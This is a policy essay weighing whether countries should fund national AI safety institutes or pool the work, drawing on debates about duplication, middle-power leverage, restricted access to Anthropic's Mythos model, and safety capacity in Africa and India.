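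The weakest-link rule also gives rich countries a selfish reason to help poor ones. Barrett reports that eradicating smallpox cost about $100 million more than controlling it, over roughly ten years, and has since saved the world about $1.35 billion a year. He puts the ratio of benefits to costs at 459 to 1, yet he describes the voluntary contributions as "miserly", and the campaign came close to failing. Since governments hesitated to fund smallpox eradication, they will probably hesitate to fund AI safety, where the return is much harder to calculate.

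Setting rules for developers is harder to classify. Blomquist and colleagues treat the development of shared safety standards as a sum, in which broad participation matters. They also warn that developers might move to countries with laxer rules, which they call "regulatory flight". But if developers can move easily, the laxest country largely determines how much protection everyone gets, which is closer to a weakest link. A government with no AI company might then have to pass a law to avoid attracting developers seeking laxer rules, even if it had no reason to fund research.

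### Scarce experts and repeated tests

The charge of duplication is strongest for general evaluations. In October 2024, Araujo and colleagues observed that each institute mainly ran general evaluations unrelated to its own country. They thought it plausible that adding institutes would bring diminishing returns, and asked what new ones should work on.

The shortage of experts makes the problem worse. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho et al., 2023) described safety specialists as "very scarce". There are presumably more of them now, but far more employers want to hire them. If a new institute hires its scientists from existing ones, it adds the cost of another office but little research. It adds more if it trains people who would otherwise have worked on something else, which a country with good universities may be able to do.

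European and British politicians worried about duplication from the start. Sifted's *The UK and US are setting up national AI safety institutes* (2023) quotes Britain's technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, as saying governments had been working "in silos" and that this had "got to stop now". Věra Jourová, a vice-president of the European Commission, said the EU's planned research body would have to cooperate with the British and American institutes to avoid duplicating their work.

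The Dutch minister for digitisation, Alexandra van Huffelen, was less keen on a network of national institutes. According to Sifted, she wanted companies to pool their safety work instead in a body like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate science. Sifted's paraphrase mentions companies but not governments, so she may not have had a joint public institute in mind. The IPCC reviews published research but does none of its own, so a similar body for AI would still need someone else to run the tests.

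The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) is something like an IPCC report for AI. Thirty governments and international bodies commissioned it, and more than 90 experts, chaired by the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio, reviewed the research on what advanced AI can do and what risks it poses. Pooling is right for this task because a good review is equally useful to every government, and few countries could assemble 90 experts for one of their own. In September 2026 the Dutch government supported a more ambitious step by publishing a call by the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission for mandatory testing of frontier AI and possibly an international oversight body (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*).

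Defenders of national institutes reply that repeated tests catch mistakes. Results depend on how testers word their prompts, which tools they give the model and how long they keep trying, so a model that looks harmless to one team may look dangerous to another. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) lists joint testing as a way for companies to detect dangers better, and cites a pilot exercise in which Anthropic and OpenAI evaluated each other's models. Araujo and colleagues also accept that redundancy often provides "additional lines of defense".

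In a simple calculation, repeating the same safety work adds little after about four teams. Suppose that a model has a dangerous flaw and that each team independently has a 50% chance of finding it. The chance that at least one team finds it is 75% with two teams, about 88% with three and about 94% with four. A fifth team adds only about three percentage points.

Even that is too optimistic, because it assumes the teams' mistakes are unrelated. Suppose instead that the standard tests miss one flaw in five, however many teams run them. Three teams then have a 70% chance of finding a given flaw, and a fourth team using the same tests raises it to 75%. If the fourth team instead used a new method that caught half of the flaws the standard tests miss, the chance would rise to 80%. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones, but the example suggests that once a few teams are running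 the standard tests, the next should try a new method. This holds even if the flaw could be catastrophic, since the new method would still be more likely to find it.

Repeating tests in several countries also keeps testing independent, because no single government can then suppress an embarrassing result. This benefit depends on how many governments the testers answer to, so a dozen laboratories under one ministry would not help much. A dozen national institutes would not help much either if one company decided what all of them could see. How much the existing institutes repeat each other's work has to be judged separately, from the record of their joint tests.

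### Designs for joint work

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a statement by AI researchers from around the world, says that AI risks are "often best addressed by coalitions". Its contributors disagreed about which research should come first. Governments that pool their money will have the same disagreement, and the main proposals for pooling would settle it differently.

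In the simplest design, several governments jointly fund an institute that tests models and shares the results with all of them. Neighbouring countries could set one up for their region, as some African researchers propose. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes a more powerful version, an international agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. The new agency would grow out of the Network in stages, first evaluating frontier models and later monitoring whether countries kept to agreed safeguards and inspecting data centres. Countries that stayed out might lose access to advanced AI chips. That threat would deal with free-riding better than an appeal for donations, but the United States and its allies, which control most of the chip supply, would have to agree to it.

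A joint institute's weak point is that the countries that pay most will expect to choose what it tests, even if contributions are compulsory. Compulsory contributions would make its budget more secure, but only about a third of the outside money for smallpox eradication came from the compulsory contributions that the World Health Organization's members had voted for. Barrett describes a similar tension in UN peacekeeping, where the permanent members of the Security Council decide on the missions and bear most of the cost. The more that other countries pay, the more they press for a say. A joint institute that relied mainly on American money would leave small countries about as dependent on Washington as they are now.

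Governments also disagree about who should belong. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) proposes putting the UN at the centre, with its scientific panel on AI in a guiding and coordinating role. Araujo and colleagues note that China has also favoured the UN, and that this would bring in developing countries, but they warn that traditional international organisations are often slow. There is some historical support for starting smaller. Blomquist and colleagues point out that nuclear, aviation and food safety all developed within countries or regions before international standards followed. A joint institute may therefore need national experts, in which case pooling would build on some national programmes rather than replace them.

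A more expensive idea is a large laboratory modelled on CERN, which Chatham House describes as jointly funded by European governments and Israel. Ho and colleagues propose an "AI Safety Project" with its own engineers, a great deal of computing power, and access to models through agreements with the leading developers. It would recruit the best researchers to work on making AI reliable and harder to misuse. They argue that safety research is a public good that countries and companies will probably underfund if left to themselves, and that a joint project gives them a place to contribute. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) adds that shared computing would bring economies of scale and help researchers from rival countries trust the results, but warns that tools for safety research could also speed up work on more powerful AI.

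Ho and colleagues acknowledge that a central laboratory might draw safety researchers away from the companies that build the models, where they can see the problems at first hand, and suggest letting people hold posts in both places. Developers might also refuse to give an international staff enough access, for fear that somebody would copy a model. Outsiders can run many evaluations by sending a model questions over the internet, which is less risky. Studying a model's inner workings requires its weights, though an older and less sensitive model may be enough. Ho and colleagues conclude that it "remains to be seen" whether such a project would be the most effective approach.

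The comparison with CERN can also mislead. According to a discussion of the essay *A CERN for AI is a distraction*, people use the label for an international institute that tests models, for a public rival to the AI companies and for a plan to secure Europe's computing power. The Centre for Future Generations' *Building CERN for AI* estimates that a European version would cost €30–35 billion over its first three years, more than two hundred times the British institute's initial funding. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) proposes that countries build advanced AI together, with CERN and the aircraft maker Airbus as precedents. Plans like these are mainly industrial policy, and the case for sharing safety research doesn't justify them. Physicists at CERN study particles that behave the same for everyone and that no company owns. A safety laboratory would need access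 to private products or enough money to build its own.

Membership could also be a problem. The European Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, said in Paris in February 2025 that she wanted a European AI project to repeat CERN's success. But Swissinfo's *Switzerland risks exclusion from Europe's 'CERN for AI'* reports that Switzerland, where CERN has its headquarters, might have only a limited role because it is outside the EU.

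The cheapest design keeps national institutes but has them specialise by agreement. Araujo and colleagues suggest that Japan and the Netherlands, which are important to computer chip production, could work on controlling the computing power behind AI. Britain and Canada, which have many AI researchers, could concentrate on research, and the EU and Brazil on rules, although Brazil's AI bill had still not become law more than a year after this suggestion. Specialisation makes good use of scarce experts and needs no new treaty or building, and a small country could choose a subject narrow enough for it to handle well.

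Pooling also leaves each country relying on the others to do what they agreed. Araujo and colleagues ask how a research institute would share information about a model with a partner institute that is part of a regulator, since companies may be less open if a regulator could see what they disclose. They suggest that the Network could have an inner group of members, who would see most of the information and accept limits on their institutes' reach, and outer groups with less access and more freedom in how they set up their institutes. That might reassure companies, but it would make the shared work less of a public good, because access would depend on membership.

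Partners can also withdraw or change their priorities. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) asserts that the United States has withdrawn from joint testing and that the Network's coordinating role is now "increasingly nominal". That seems too strong, since the United States helped complete the Network's guidance for evaluators a few months later. The paper also notes that the British institute's mandate shifted twice in 15 months, from broad AI safety towards national security, leaving out concerns that civil society groups had raised. A country that had relied on Britain to study those concerns would have had to find another partner or hire its own experts.

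## The view that most countries have too little leverage

Frontier models come from companies in two countries, the United States and China. Sceptics of national AI safety programmes conclude that governments elsewhere cannot decide how developers train a model, what they test it for or when they release it. They add that trying to do so uses money and attention that would do more good on other work, such as securing a country's hospitals and power grid.

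The argument is mostly about middle powers, a term with no settled definition. Here it means a country or bloc that hosts no frontier developer but whose market, resources or regional influence gives it some say over AI. If middle powers such as Japan and Germany have too little leverage to affect frontier models, smaller economies such as Paraguay presumably have even less.

### Leicht's argument

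Anton Leicht's *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong* (January 2026) makes this case to the people who fund, research and campaign for AI safety. Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, shares many of their worries about advanced AI. But he criticises them for treating middle powers as a way to influence the United States and China, by pushing for safety laws in the EU and Britain, lobbying governments to press the two great powers, and seeking signatories for a treaty.

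Leicht thinks foreign governments will back down on their laws as soon as those laws seriously hurt a developer. His main example is the AI Act, whose enforcement the EU has delayed several times. He grants that the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice is effective. But he argues that if a rule became too burdensome, a developer could ask the US administration for help, and he doubts that the EU would then enforce the rule. He is also unsure that the European rules add much to a Californian law, SB 53, which requires the largest developers to publish safety plans and report critical incidents.

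He considers treaties even less promising, because he sees no way an American government would let other countries decide how American companies develop AI. He credits two AI safety organisations, Conjecture and ControlAI, with being honest about what it would take to force such a treaty. As he describes their plan, middle powers would jointly threaten to sabotage critical digital infrastructure. He thinks it would be impossible to persuade them to join, because any of them could gain by defecting.

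He expects foreign influence to shrink further. Laws such as the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, work best abroad when mid-level officials settle the details before many politicians pay attention. But governments now regard AI as strategic, and the US government watches anyone who tries to regulate its companies.

Leicht thinks that trying also does harm. American opponents of safety rules can dismiss them as European imports. Campaigners lose credibility at home when they ask a government to use its limited influence for the benefit of the whole world, and this gives them less say on problems the government could solve. The movement also has few skilled people, so those who work on treaties are not working on cyber defence.

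This is a strong argument about how campaigners should use their time. It applies less directly to public spending, because a finance ministry that cancels an AI safety institute may not give the money to cyber defence. It applies more directly to specialists, because a country with thirty people who can test AI systems has to choose what they work on. The argument also concerns governments' power to compel developers. A developer can adopt a good safety method from a laboratory in Zurich or Seoul without any government forcing it to, so a lack of leverage counts against regulation much more than against research.

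### Rules in twenty middle powers

Leicht's essay gives little detail about what these governments have done. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) reviews their laws, guidance, strategies and bills up to 30 July 2026. Five of the twenty are in Europe (the United Kingdom, France, Germany, Switzerland and the EU), four in the Americas (Brazil, Canada, Chile and Peru) and three in Africa (Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa). The other eight are Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Singapore, India, Australia, Israel and the United Arab Emirates.

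A jurisdiction qualified as a middle power only if no company headquartered there had trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. France's Mistral AI and Canada's Cohere fall below that threshold. Britain is on the list although Google DeepMind is based in London, presumably because DeepMind's parent company is American. The jurisdiction also had to have some influence on how people use, buy or regulate AI, which is why Kenya and Nigeria are included.

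Schwab and colleagues found 382 provisions on general-purpose AI in 101 documents. Only 85 of the provisions, or 22%, are in binding law, and the EU (26) and Brazil (18) have more than half of those. Ten of the twenty jurisdictions have no binding provision of their own. South Africa has no provisions at all, having withdrawn its draft AI policy in April 2026.

| What the rules cover | What Schwab and colleagues found | How far they bind |
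|---|---|---|
| Assessing large-scale risks | Provisions in 16 jurisdictions | Only the EU and South Korea bind developers across the economy |
| Testing models and checking claims about them | 136 provisions | Six are in binding law, and two of these reach the developer |
| Banning uses, abilities or harmful results | 127 prohibitions | About half of the bans on uses are binding, but only a fifth of the bans on abilities |
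| Reporting serious incidents | 27 provisions | Only EU law binds the companies that provide models |

According to the paper's abstract, no jurisdiction outside the EU requires developers to evaluate their models, but the paper's detailed count also includes a South Korean law. The EU presumes that a model carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, though the developer can contest this. South Korea's threshold is ten times higher and comes with two further conditions, so a model trained with between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ operations faces the stricter duties only in the EU.

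Most of the testing rules are weak in other ways too. Ninety of the 136 provide for self-assessment, and only thirty allow for an independent tester. The documents usually name a type of test but set no standard for passing it. Eleven jurisdictions have set up an evaluation body, but only the EU's AI Office can act on what it finds. Brazil, Chile, Kenya and Nigeria have drafted bills that would put much stricter duties on developers, but none has passed.

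Schwab and colleagues conclude that middle powers agree on which subjects their AI rules should cover, but that the rules differ widely in legal force. Most of the rules apply to organisations that buy or use AI, so they say these governments have "already made the pivot that Leicht recommends", which is only partly right. Leicht wants governments to build defences and plan for economic upheaval, whereas Schwab and colleagues' mapping counts rules and contains no budgets. A guideline on how ministries should buy chatbots, for example, does little to stop an AI-assisted attack on a hospital.

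The mapping also covers what the documents require, not whether anyone complies. The researchers' interviews and expert reviews suggest that guidance can work without legal force. A Japanese expert said companies understand a ministry's guidance to mean "obey". In Chile, the consumer agency recommended that businesses be open about their use of AI, and chatbots on commercial websites now identify themselves. A bank in the Emirates that ignored the central bank's guidance would risk its licence. In each case the government was dealing with firms within its reach, which supports the sceptics' view of which firms it can influence.

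The mapping is weaker evidence that middle powers could not bind developers, because most have not tried. It also leaves out defence and voluntary agreements, including those that let the British institute test models before release. The researchers acknowledge that the EU does well partly because they based their categories in part on the AI Act.

### Access to Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that it would not make its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, generally available. The model could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). Defenders could use the same ability to find flaws in their own software first, so Anthropic gave access to selected organisations through Project Glasswing, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, JPMorganChase, Microsoft and Nvidia.

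Few governments were among them. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) lists twelve partners, more than 40 unnamed organisations, the US government and its agencies, and the UK AI Security Institute. Anthropic offered the EU access only after talks. In mid-May, Semafor's *Japan, EU seek out AI models for cyber defense* reported that the company had refused EU regulators access, and that OpenAI had said it would let the EU use its latest model. Three Japanese banks had reportedly received Mythos after the US Treasury secretary met Japan's prime minister.

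On 2 June Anthropic gave about 150 more organisations access to Mythos, in over 15 countries and in sectors such as power, water and health care (MLex, *Anthropic expands Mythos access to 150 new organizations in 15 countries*, 2026). Hatz, Wan and Andersson Lipcsey (2026) write that these included the EU's cybersecurity agency and NATO, though they call the model Mythos 5, which is a later version.

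The opening lasted ten days, until 12 June, when the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to Mythos 5 and to Fable 5, a related model that the company had just released to the public. The government gave no detailed reason, according to ASPI's *US export control on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), but Anthropic suggested that officials feared users could get round the safeguards. The company then suspended both models for everyone, according to Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026). Nolan's *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (2026) says the order confirmed some of Europe's worst fears. By July the US government had changed its mind again, which Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) describes as part of a shift towards ad hoc government control.

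Sceptics can fairly cite these events as evidence that other governments have little say. The EU has about 450 million consumers and the strongest AI law in the mapping, yet an American company could refuse its regulators in May and an American official could cut off its cybersecurity agency in June. Future access may be no more secure. The White House issued an executive order on 2 June asking developers to submit new models voluntarily for testing before general release. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* explains that the US government would see the most capable models before any other trusted partner, and that the threshold for including a model is classified.

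Britain's experience supports the advocates' case better. Its institute had access in April and published an evaluation, and the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, told Reuters that many other countries wanted to learn from its work. Developers have a reason to share a model with testers who can tell them something useful. But Chatham House names no other foreign institute, although Japan, Canada and several other countries had one by then. Some of those institutes may be among the unnamed organisations, but founding an institute did not guarantee access. Britain's had a head start, a large staff and existing agreements with the companies.

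The episode also shows the difference between two kinds of dependence. A government without experts depends on others to tell it what a model can do, and can reduce that dependence by hiring some. But safety spending will not stop a government without a frontier developer from depending on others for the model itself.

### Other uses for the money

Leicht's first alternative is protection against misuse. He expects criminals to target rich middle powers early, because their people have money and their governments have been slow to prepare. He argues that an American government worried about misuse might regulate the models, but European governments can't, so they would have to pay for defences instead. He would also fund protective technologies, aiming to have them ready before dangerous uses of AI become common. European countries are already rearming, which gives them an opportunity to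 build these defences and some of the budget.

The leak reports in Japan and the Medicare breach in Australia suggest that he is right about ordinary cyber security. Better defences make a hospital safer whichever company built the attacker's AI model, and whether or not the US government cooperates. These defences also work against attackers who don't use AI, so the money is not wasted if forecasts about AI turn out wrong.

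The second alternative is to bargain for access. In a later essay, *Import Imperatives*, Anton Leicht argues that middle powers lack the capital, energy, chips and talent to build frontier models and should negotiate terms for importing them. *How can the middle powers avoid getting trounced*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, suggests that they ask for the same commercial terms as American companies and comparable access for their armed forces. The AI companies might welcome this because it would bring them more customers.

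Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* lists critical minerals, cheap energy for data centres, a large market and valuable local data as things that different countries can offer in return. Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea have parts of the chip supply chain, which give them more power than almost any other country. Leicht calls this real leverage but thinks that using it to halt AI development would be economic suicide. Stanford FSI says a country may be able to make such a threat only once, because its customers will then look for other suppliers.

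Leicht has since become more interested in a joint effort by middle powers to build a frontier model. In June 2026 he told the podcast host Tom Reed that the idea was promising but probably wouldn't happen. As a fallback, he suggested that countries own whatever stays scarce once intelligence is cheap, such as chip-making equipment, memory and manufacturing. He admitted that the United States would still have the stronger bargaining position and a reason to build its own factories.

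Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) is less ambitious. It finds middle powers severely constrained on nearly every input to AI, and advises those that side with one superpower to practise "informed dependence", which means putting the terms of access into formal agreements where possible, watching the risks and keeping a way out. One way out is to use models that anyone can download. ORF Middle East considers Chinese models of this kind good enough for most business tasks, at a fraction of the price of American ones. They are less able to replace a model that finds software flaws nobody else can find.

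A third alternative is buying power. Japan's guideline for government purchases of generative AI requires suppliers to pass checks before a system goes into use and again after a major update. Such conditions bind only companies that want to sell to the government, but if several large economies demanded the same evidence, developers would have a good reason to produce it. RUSI's *Middle Powers Must Win the AI Deployment Race* also urges Britain and Canada to combine their expertise, resources and standards, mainly to put AI to practical use faster.

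Bargaining is a poor alternative for most countries because they have no chip industry, little spare electricity and a small market. A government that trades cheap energy for access to a model also cannot trade the same energy for a promise of better testing. Its negotiators would need to know which models matter, what a developer could withhold and how to check that the developer was keeping its word, which is a reason to employ a few of the experts whom advocates of national programmes want to hire.

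### Conditions of sale, neutral testing and resilience

Defenders of national programmes reply that a country with a large market can set conditions of sale. A developer will respond by changing its model for all customers only if this costs less than making a separate version for that market, and less than it earns there. If both options would cost more than it earns there, it will leave that market.

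Schwab and colleagues report a disagreement about how this applies to the EU. One side points out that much of AI compliance is paperwork, so a company can sell the same model everywhere and write the full risk assessment only for Europeans. In that case S is low and other countries gain nothing. The other side replies that the safety measures in the EU's code of practice apply to the model itself, which makes a separate European version expensive and the European standard effectively global. The second argument seems stronger for the most dangerous abilities, since removing them usually means altering the model. But the calculation leaves out Leicht's political objection that the company could ask Washington to get the rule dropped. The EU has only just begun to apply its rules for general-purpose models, so nobody has seen how a serious confrontation would end.

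A developer that earns $5 million a year in a small country will not retrain its model to suit that country's parliament. The country could copy the EU's conditions, which would cost the developer little extra to meet, or join a regional market large enough to have leverage.

The reply about neutral testing is that even a small country can gain influence if rivals trust it. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (2026) argues that when great powers cannot check each other's AI systems or promises, technically capable middle powers can gain influence by certifying and auditing them. This is plausible for a country like Singapore or Switzerland, which both sides might accept. The work would require expertise, so this is one of the few arguments in the debate for a serious research programme in a small state. But the rivals would have to invite the country to do it, and they would need only a few neutral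 testers. Whether coalitions of middle powers could help bring about an agreement is a separate question.

The Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* takes a similar view. This request for proposals offers about $10 million for work on how middle powers can help make AI safe. Astralis says their roles could include independent evaluation and verifying agreements, and it cites the AI Act, the British institute and the Singapore Consensus as their achievements so far. Astralis is looking for projects to fund, so it has an interest in the idea that middle powers matter, and its list of achievements does not show that any developer made a safer model as a result. Leicht is one of its advisers, so he and the people he criticises may be closer than his essay suggests. The countries Astralis names, which include Britain, Japan, Canada and Switzerland, are all rich.

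Brookings argues that no middle power can match the United States or China alone, but that together middle powers can keep some choice about the technology they use. It does not recommend self-sufficiency.

The last reply is that resilience is itself safety policy, since the definition of a national AI safety programme does not require it to influence developers. A country that followed Leicht's advice would pay people to work out how AI changes the threats to its banks, hospitals and laboratories, and then to defend them. Such a programme would be useful to any country with any of these institutions. His argument is still a strong one against a small country assigning its few experts to write rules for companies that could simply stop selling there.

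## The view from less wealthy countries

Japan or Germany could afford an AI safety programme even if it gained them little influence. Many poorer countries would struggle to pay for one, and people there disagree about whether to try. Some think the work is urgent because companies rarely test imported AI systems for local use. Others would rather spend the money on clinics, electricity or schools. Some people also complain that rich countries define "safety" in a way that leaves out the worst harms in poorer countries.

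### Disagreements about priorities

One argument for acting now is that imported AI systems can fail in local conditions. Segun, Adams and colleagues, in *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (2025), point out that frontier models are trained mostly on Western data and that African developers have had to adapt them. They accept that people in Africa may use AI less, but think the harm could be worse because governments are less able to deal with it. Mayank Vatsa, a professor at IIT Jodhpur, has complained that India lacks its own benchmarks, or standard tests (*India must be part of AI safety regulation talks*, Business Standard, 2026). *India must urgently get its own AI Safety Institute* (Hindustan Times, 2026) warns that if India waits, it will inherit other countries' idea of safety.

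The South Centre (2025), an intergovernmental organisation of developing countries, is more worried about being left behind. It considers adopting AI "even more urgent" because a few actors control most of the world's data and computing power, which could leave African countries without digital industries. Indian officials likewise see no reason to slow down and want to concentrate on applications, according to Business Standard's *No reason for India to slow AI push, focus is on applications* (2026). Neither opposes safety work, but a finance minister with a small budget could go further and argue that even useful safety work should wait until clinics have nurses and reliable power.

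That is a good argument against an expensive institute, but a weaker one against a small expert unit, because the ministries that run clinics and schools also buy AI. Segun and colleagues warn that power cuts could interrupt AI systems that diagnose patients. If a health ministry buys a system that fails, it has wasted health money, so checking the system first is arguably health spending. A government also can't always redirect money, since a foreign grant for AI research won't pay for nurses. The shortage of skilled people is a more serious constraint, because an engineer who joins a safety institute is no longer available to maintain a hospital's network.

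The complaint about definitions comes partly from people who work on AI safety. Jonathan Shock of the University of Cape Town, which hosts the new African Hub on AI Safety, Peace and Security, says much of the world's safety work "has focused on existential risks", meaning threats to humanity's survival. He calls these important, but thinks researchers have neglected problems in African countries (IT-Online). *About the Hub* emphasises fake images and disinformation that harm women and girls.

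Araujo and colleagues answered such complaints by arguing that existing agencies can deal better with AI's effects in their own fields. But this assumes that the agencies exist. Segun and colleagues report that 36 of Africa's 54 countries have data protection laws and only 11 have a national policy on electronic waste. Where no agency deals with a harm, nobody will address it unless the institute does. But an institute that took on jobs, waste, disinformation and dangerous models would need far more staff than these countries can spare, so it could reasonably concentrate on what testing can reveal. For example, it can test whether a model will write hate speech in Oromo, one of Ethiopia's main languages, but it can do little about electronic waste.

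### An agenda for Africa

Segun and colleagues follow the *International AI Safety Report* in sorting risks into malicious use, malfunctions and effects on society as a whole. Their examples of malicious use include faked voices in mobile money scams and extremist propaganda. They also cite OpenAI's ban on the accounts of a Ghanaian youth organisation that used ChatGPT to write comments on its own posts before an election.

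Some of the AI threats described in less wealthy countries come from governments. Police in Uganda said that facial recognition cameras had helped them arrest more than 836 suspects, and activists there fear that the state will misuse the cameras. Such fears complicate the case for a national programme. Araujo and colleagues thought that being part of government helped the first AI safety institutes, but people who fear their government's use of AI may not trust an institute that answers to it.

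As an example of a malfunction, the paper reports that Meta's moderation software in the Middle East and North Africa wrongly flagged posts 77% of the time in 2020. Meta also failed to catch hate speech during Ethiopia's Tigray war. These failures suggest that a large company can neglect safety in places that matter less to its business. Today's models work differently, so the failures are poor evidence about them, which is a reason to run new tests. Among the wider effects, Segun and colleagues worry most about the loss of work that foreign companies have outsourced to Africa. An industry association counts almost two million digital workers in Kenya, and AI could replace many of them.

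The paper proposes a plan with five parts:

- AI policy that starts from human rights and protects the most vulnerable people first;
- an African AI safety institute;
- public education about AI, from schoolchildren to policymakers;
- an early warning system for deepfakes and disinformation, with benchmarks in more than 25 African languages;
- a yearly African Union forum on AI safety, with a mandate of at least ten years, which would also negotiate with technology companies on behalf of all its members.

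The institute would serve the whole continent. It would test AI models developed in Africa, study risks in the region and help governments with policy. Segun and colleagues also want it to obtain enough computing power to evaluate frontier models and send local teams to work on particular problems such as disinformation.

A continental institute is more realistic than 54 national ones, and the language benchmarks are probably the most useful part of the proposal, because no foreign institute has much reason to write them. But Segun and colleagues give no budget or staff numbers and don't explain how member states would divide the cost. Their list of tasks is also long for a new institute. If it began with the language benchmarks, it could show results within a year or two and might then find it easier to raise money for the rest.

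### The capacity gap

A capacity gap is a lack of the money, staff, computing power or access to models needed to do safety work. People often describe this gap with figures that are old, indirect or both.

Segun and colleagues report that Africa hosts less than 1% of the world's supercomputers and about 2% of its data centres. They took these numbers from an undated web page of the AI Hub for Sustainable Development, which opened in Rome in June 2025. The number of supercomputers is only a rough measure of the ability to test AI. Testers can do much of their work over the internet, and they need their own powerful chips mainly for large automated tests or for studying a model's inner workings.

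Time on graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that run most AI models, is a better measure. UNDP's *Nairobi AI Forum 2026 Drives AI Adoption and Impact* (2026) quotes Italy's ambassador to Kenya as saying that the forum had helped distribute 1.5 million GPU hours, which equals about 170 GPUs running for a year. India's government announced in January 2025 that more than 18,000 GPUs would be available through its national AI programme. If the chips were similar, India's could do the same work in three and a half days. The gap between India and most of Africa may therefore be as important as the gap between rich and poor countries.

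Nobody seems to have counted the AI safety specialists in poorer countries, but individual organisations give some idea of the scale. The Global Center on AI Governance is one of the best-known research organisations in its field in Africa. Its *Annual Report 2025/2026* (2026) lists a team of 13, and safety is only part of their work. According to Manifund's *Fund a fellow for the Cooperative AI Research Fellowship*, a research fellowship in Cape Town had money for six fellows and room for up to nine more, so a lack of money seems to be what limits training, at least there.

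The most quoted figure on government activity comes from the Global Index on Responsible AI, which found evidence of work on AI's safety, accuracy or reliability in only 11 of 41 African states. Its researchers collected their data between November 2021 and November 2023, mostly before the Bletchley summit, so the figure is out of date. It also overstates what governments were doing, because the index counted work by companies and civil society too. Only Kenya had evidence of government rules, government action and private initiatives together.

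Kenya is the only African member of the Network, the main forum on testing methods, and the only one of its ten members that is not rich. Its membership does not show how much influence it has over the tests.

### What Kenya and India have set up

Kenya became prominent in AI diplomacy before it had built much at home. President William Ruto appointed Philip Thigo as special envoy on technology in March 2024, making Kenya the first African country with such a post (Opoku, in *What Kenya gets right on AI governance*). Thigo also represents Kenya in the Network.

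On 30 June 2026 Kenya's government created a cabinet committee to steer its AI strategy. Its mandate covers jobs, growth and public services as well as safeguards, according to CIPIT's *The Standing Cabinet Committee on Artificial Intelligence*. A bill published that month would establish an independent AI commissioner (EY, *Kenya publishes Artificial Intelligence Bill, 2026*, 2026). Kenya has also signed a declaration with Anthropic on skills, research, safety and the use of AI in government (Nyambura, *Kenya signs AI deal with Claude to boost public-sector skills*). In September, Thigo said the country was working on a declaration on AI safety with partners including Australia and the United Kingdom. Capital FM's *Kenya to lead African AI safety initiative* (2026) describes child safety as a particular focus.

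Kenya does not appear to have published staffing or budget figures for an AI safety institute. Its five-year AI strategy would cost 152 billion shillings (roughly $1.2 billion), but this covers research, innovation and the use of AI across the economy. The International Science Council (2026) finds that most money for AI research in Kenya comes from foreign grants and multinational companies. By the definition used here, Kenya has the beginnings of a policy but not yet the sustained public funding and staff of a national AI safety programme.

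India announced its AI safety institute in January 2025. The institute is a hub that universities and companies join to take on projects (IndiaAI, *India Takes the Lead*, 2025). IndiaAI, the government's AI programme, wants the institute to develop approaches to safety "relevant to the developing world".

The published budget is small. The institute belongs to the programme's Safe & Trusted AI section, which was to receive 204.6 million rupees (20.46 crore) over five years, or about $2.4 million at the exchange rate of the time, according to the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology's *Progress of IndiaAI Mission* (2024). That is 0.2% of the whole programme's budget, and computing power was to receive more than 220 times as much. Brazil's planned centre for algorithmic transparency has a similar share of that country's AI plan. The Indian figure predates the institute's announcement,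 and the government may have added money since.

By December 2024 the ministry had chosen eight projects for this part of the programme. Judging by their titles, most deal with bias, privacy or ways of explaining and auditing what an AI system does. One is about bias in health care, and another is about making a trained model forget some of its data. This fits the view that poorer countries should set their own safety priorities, but it leaves India dependent on others to test AI systems for the most dangerous abilities. The Hindustan Times article calling for an Indian institute appeared twenty months after the government announced one, so at least some people in India don't think the existing body is enough.

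### Regional schemes and who pays for them

Africa now has a regional centre, though not the continental institute that Segun and colleagues proposed. Two months after their paper, the British government announced that the University of Cape Town would host an African hub for AI safety, security and peace. Its announcement, *UK announces major AI for development initiatives at G20 in South Africa*, says the hub will train researchers and policymakers, and develop tools for detecting risks in several African languages. The university leads the hub with the Global Center on AI Governance, where several of the paper's authors work.

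The hub belongs to a university, so African governments neither pay for it nor decide what it does. That may protect it from political pressure, which matters if governments are among the threats. But a ministry in Malawi has no right to ask it for a test. South Africa, which hosts the hub, has also withdrawn its draft AI policy, so the hub has little national policy to inform.

Other schemes share knowledge without a common institute. A network of policymakers links Rwanda, South Africa, Ghana, Kenya, Uganda, Indonesia and India, with support from Germany's development agency. Research groups from Africa, India and Brazil launched a Global South Network on Trustworthy AI during India's AI summit. Singapore has brought its South-East Asian neighbours together to test models in their own languages. A new standards centre in Eswatini aims to reduce Africa's reliance on outside assessments (Omelo,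 in *Africa seeks control of AI safety as Eswatini launches standards centre*).

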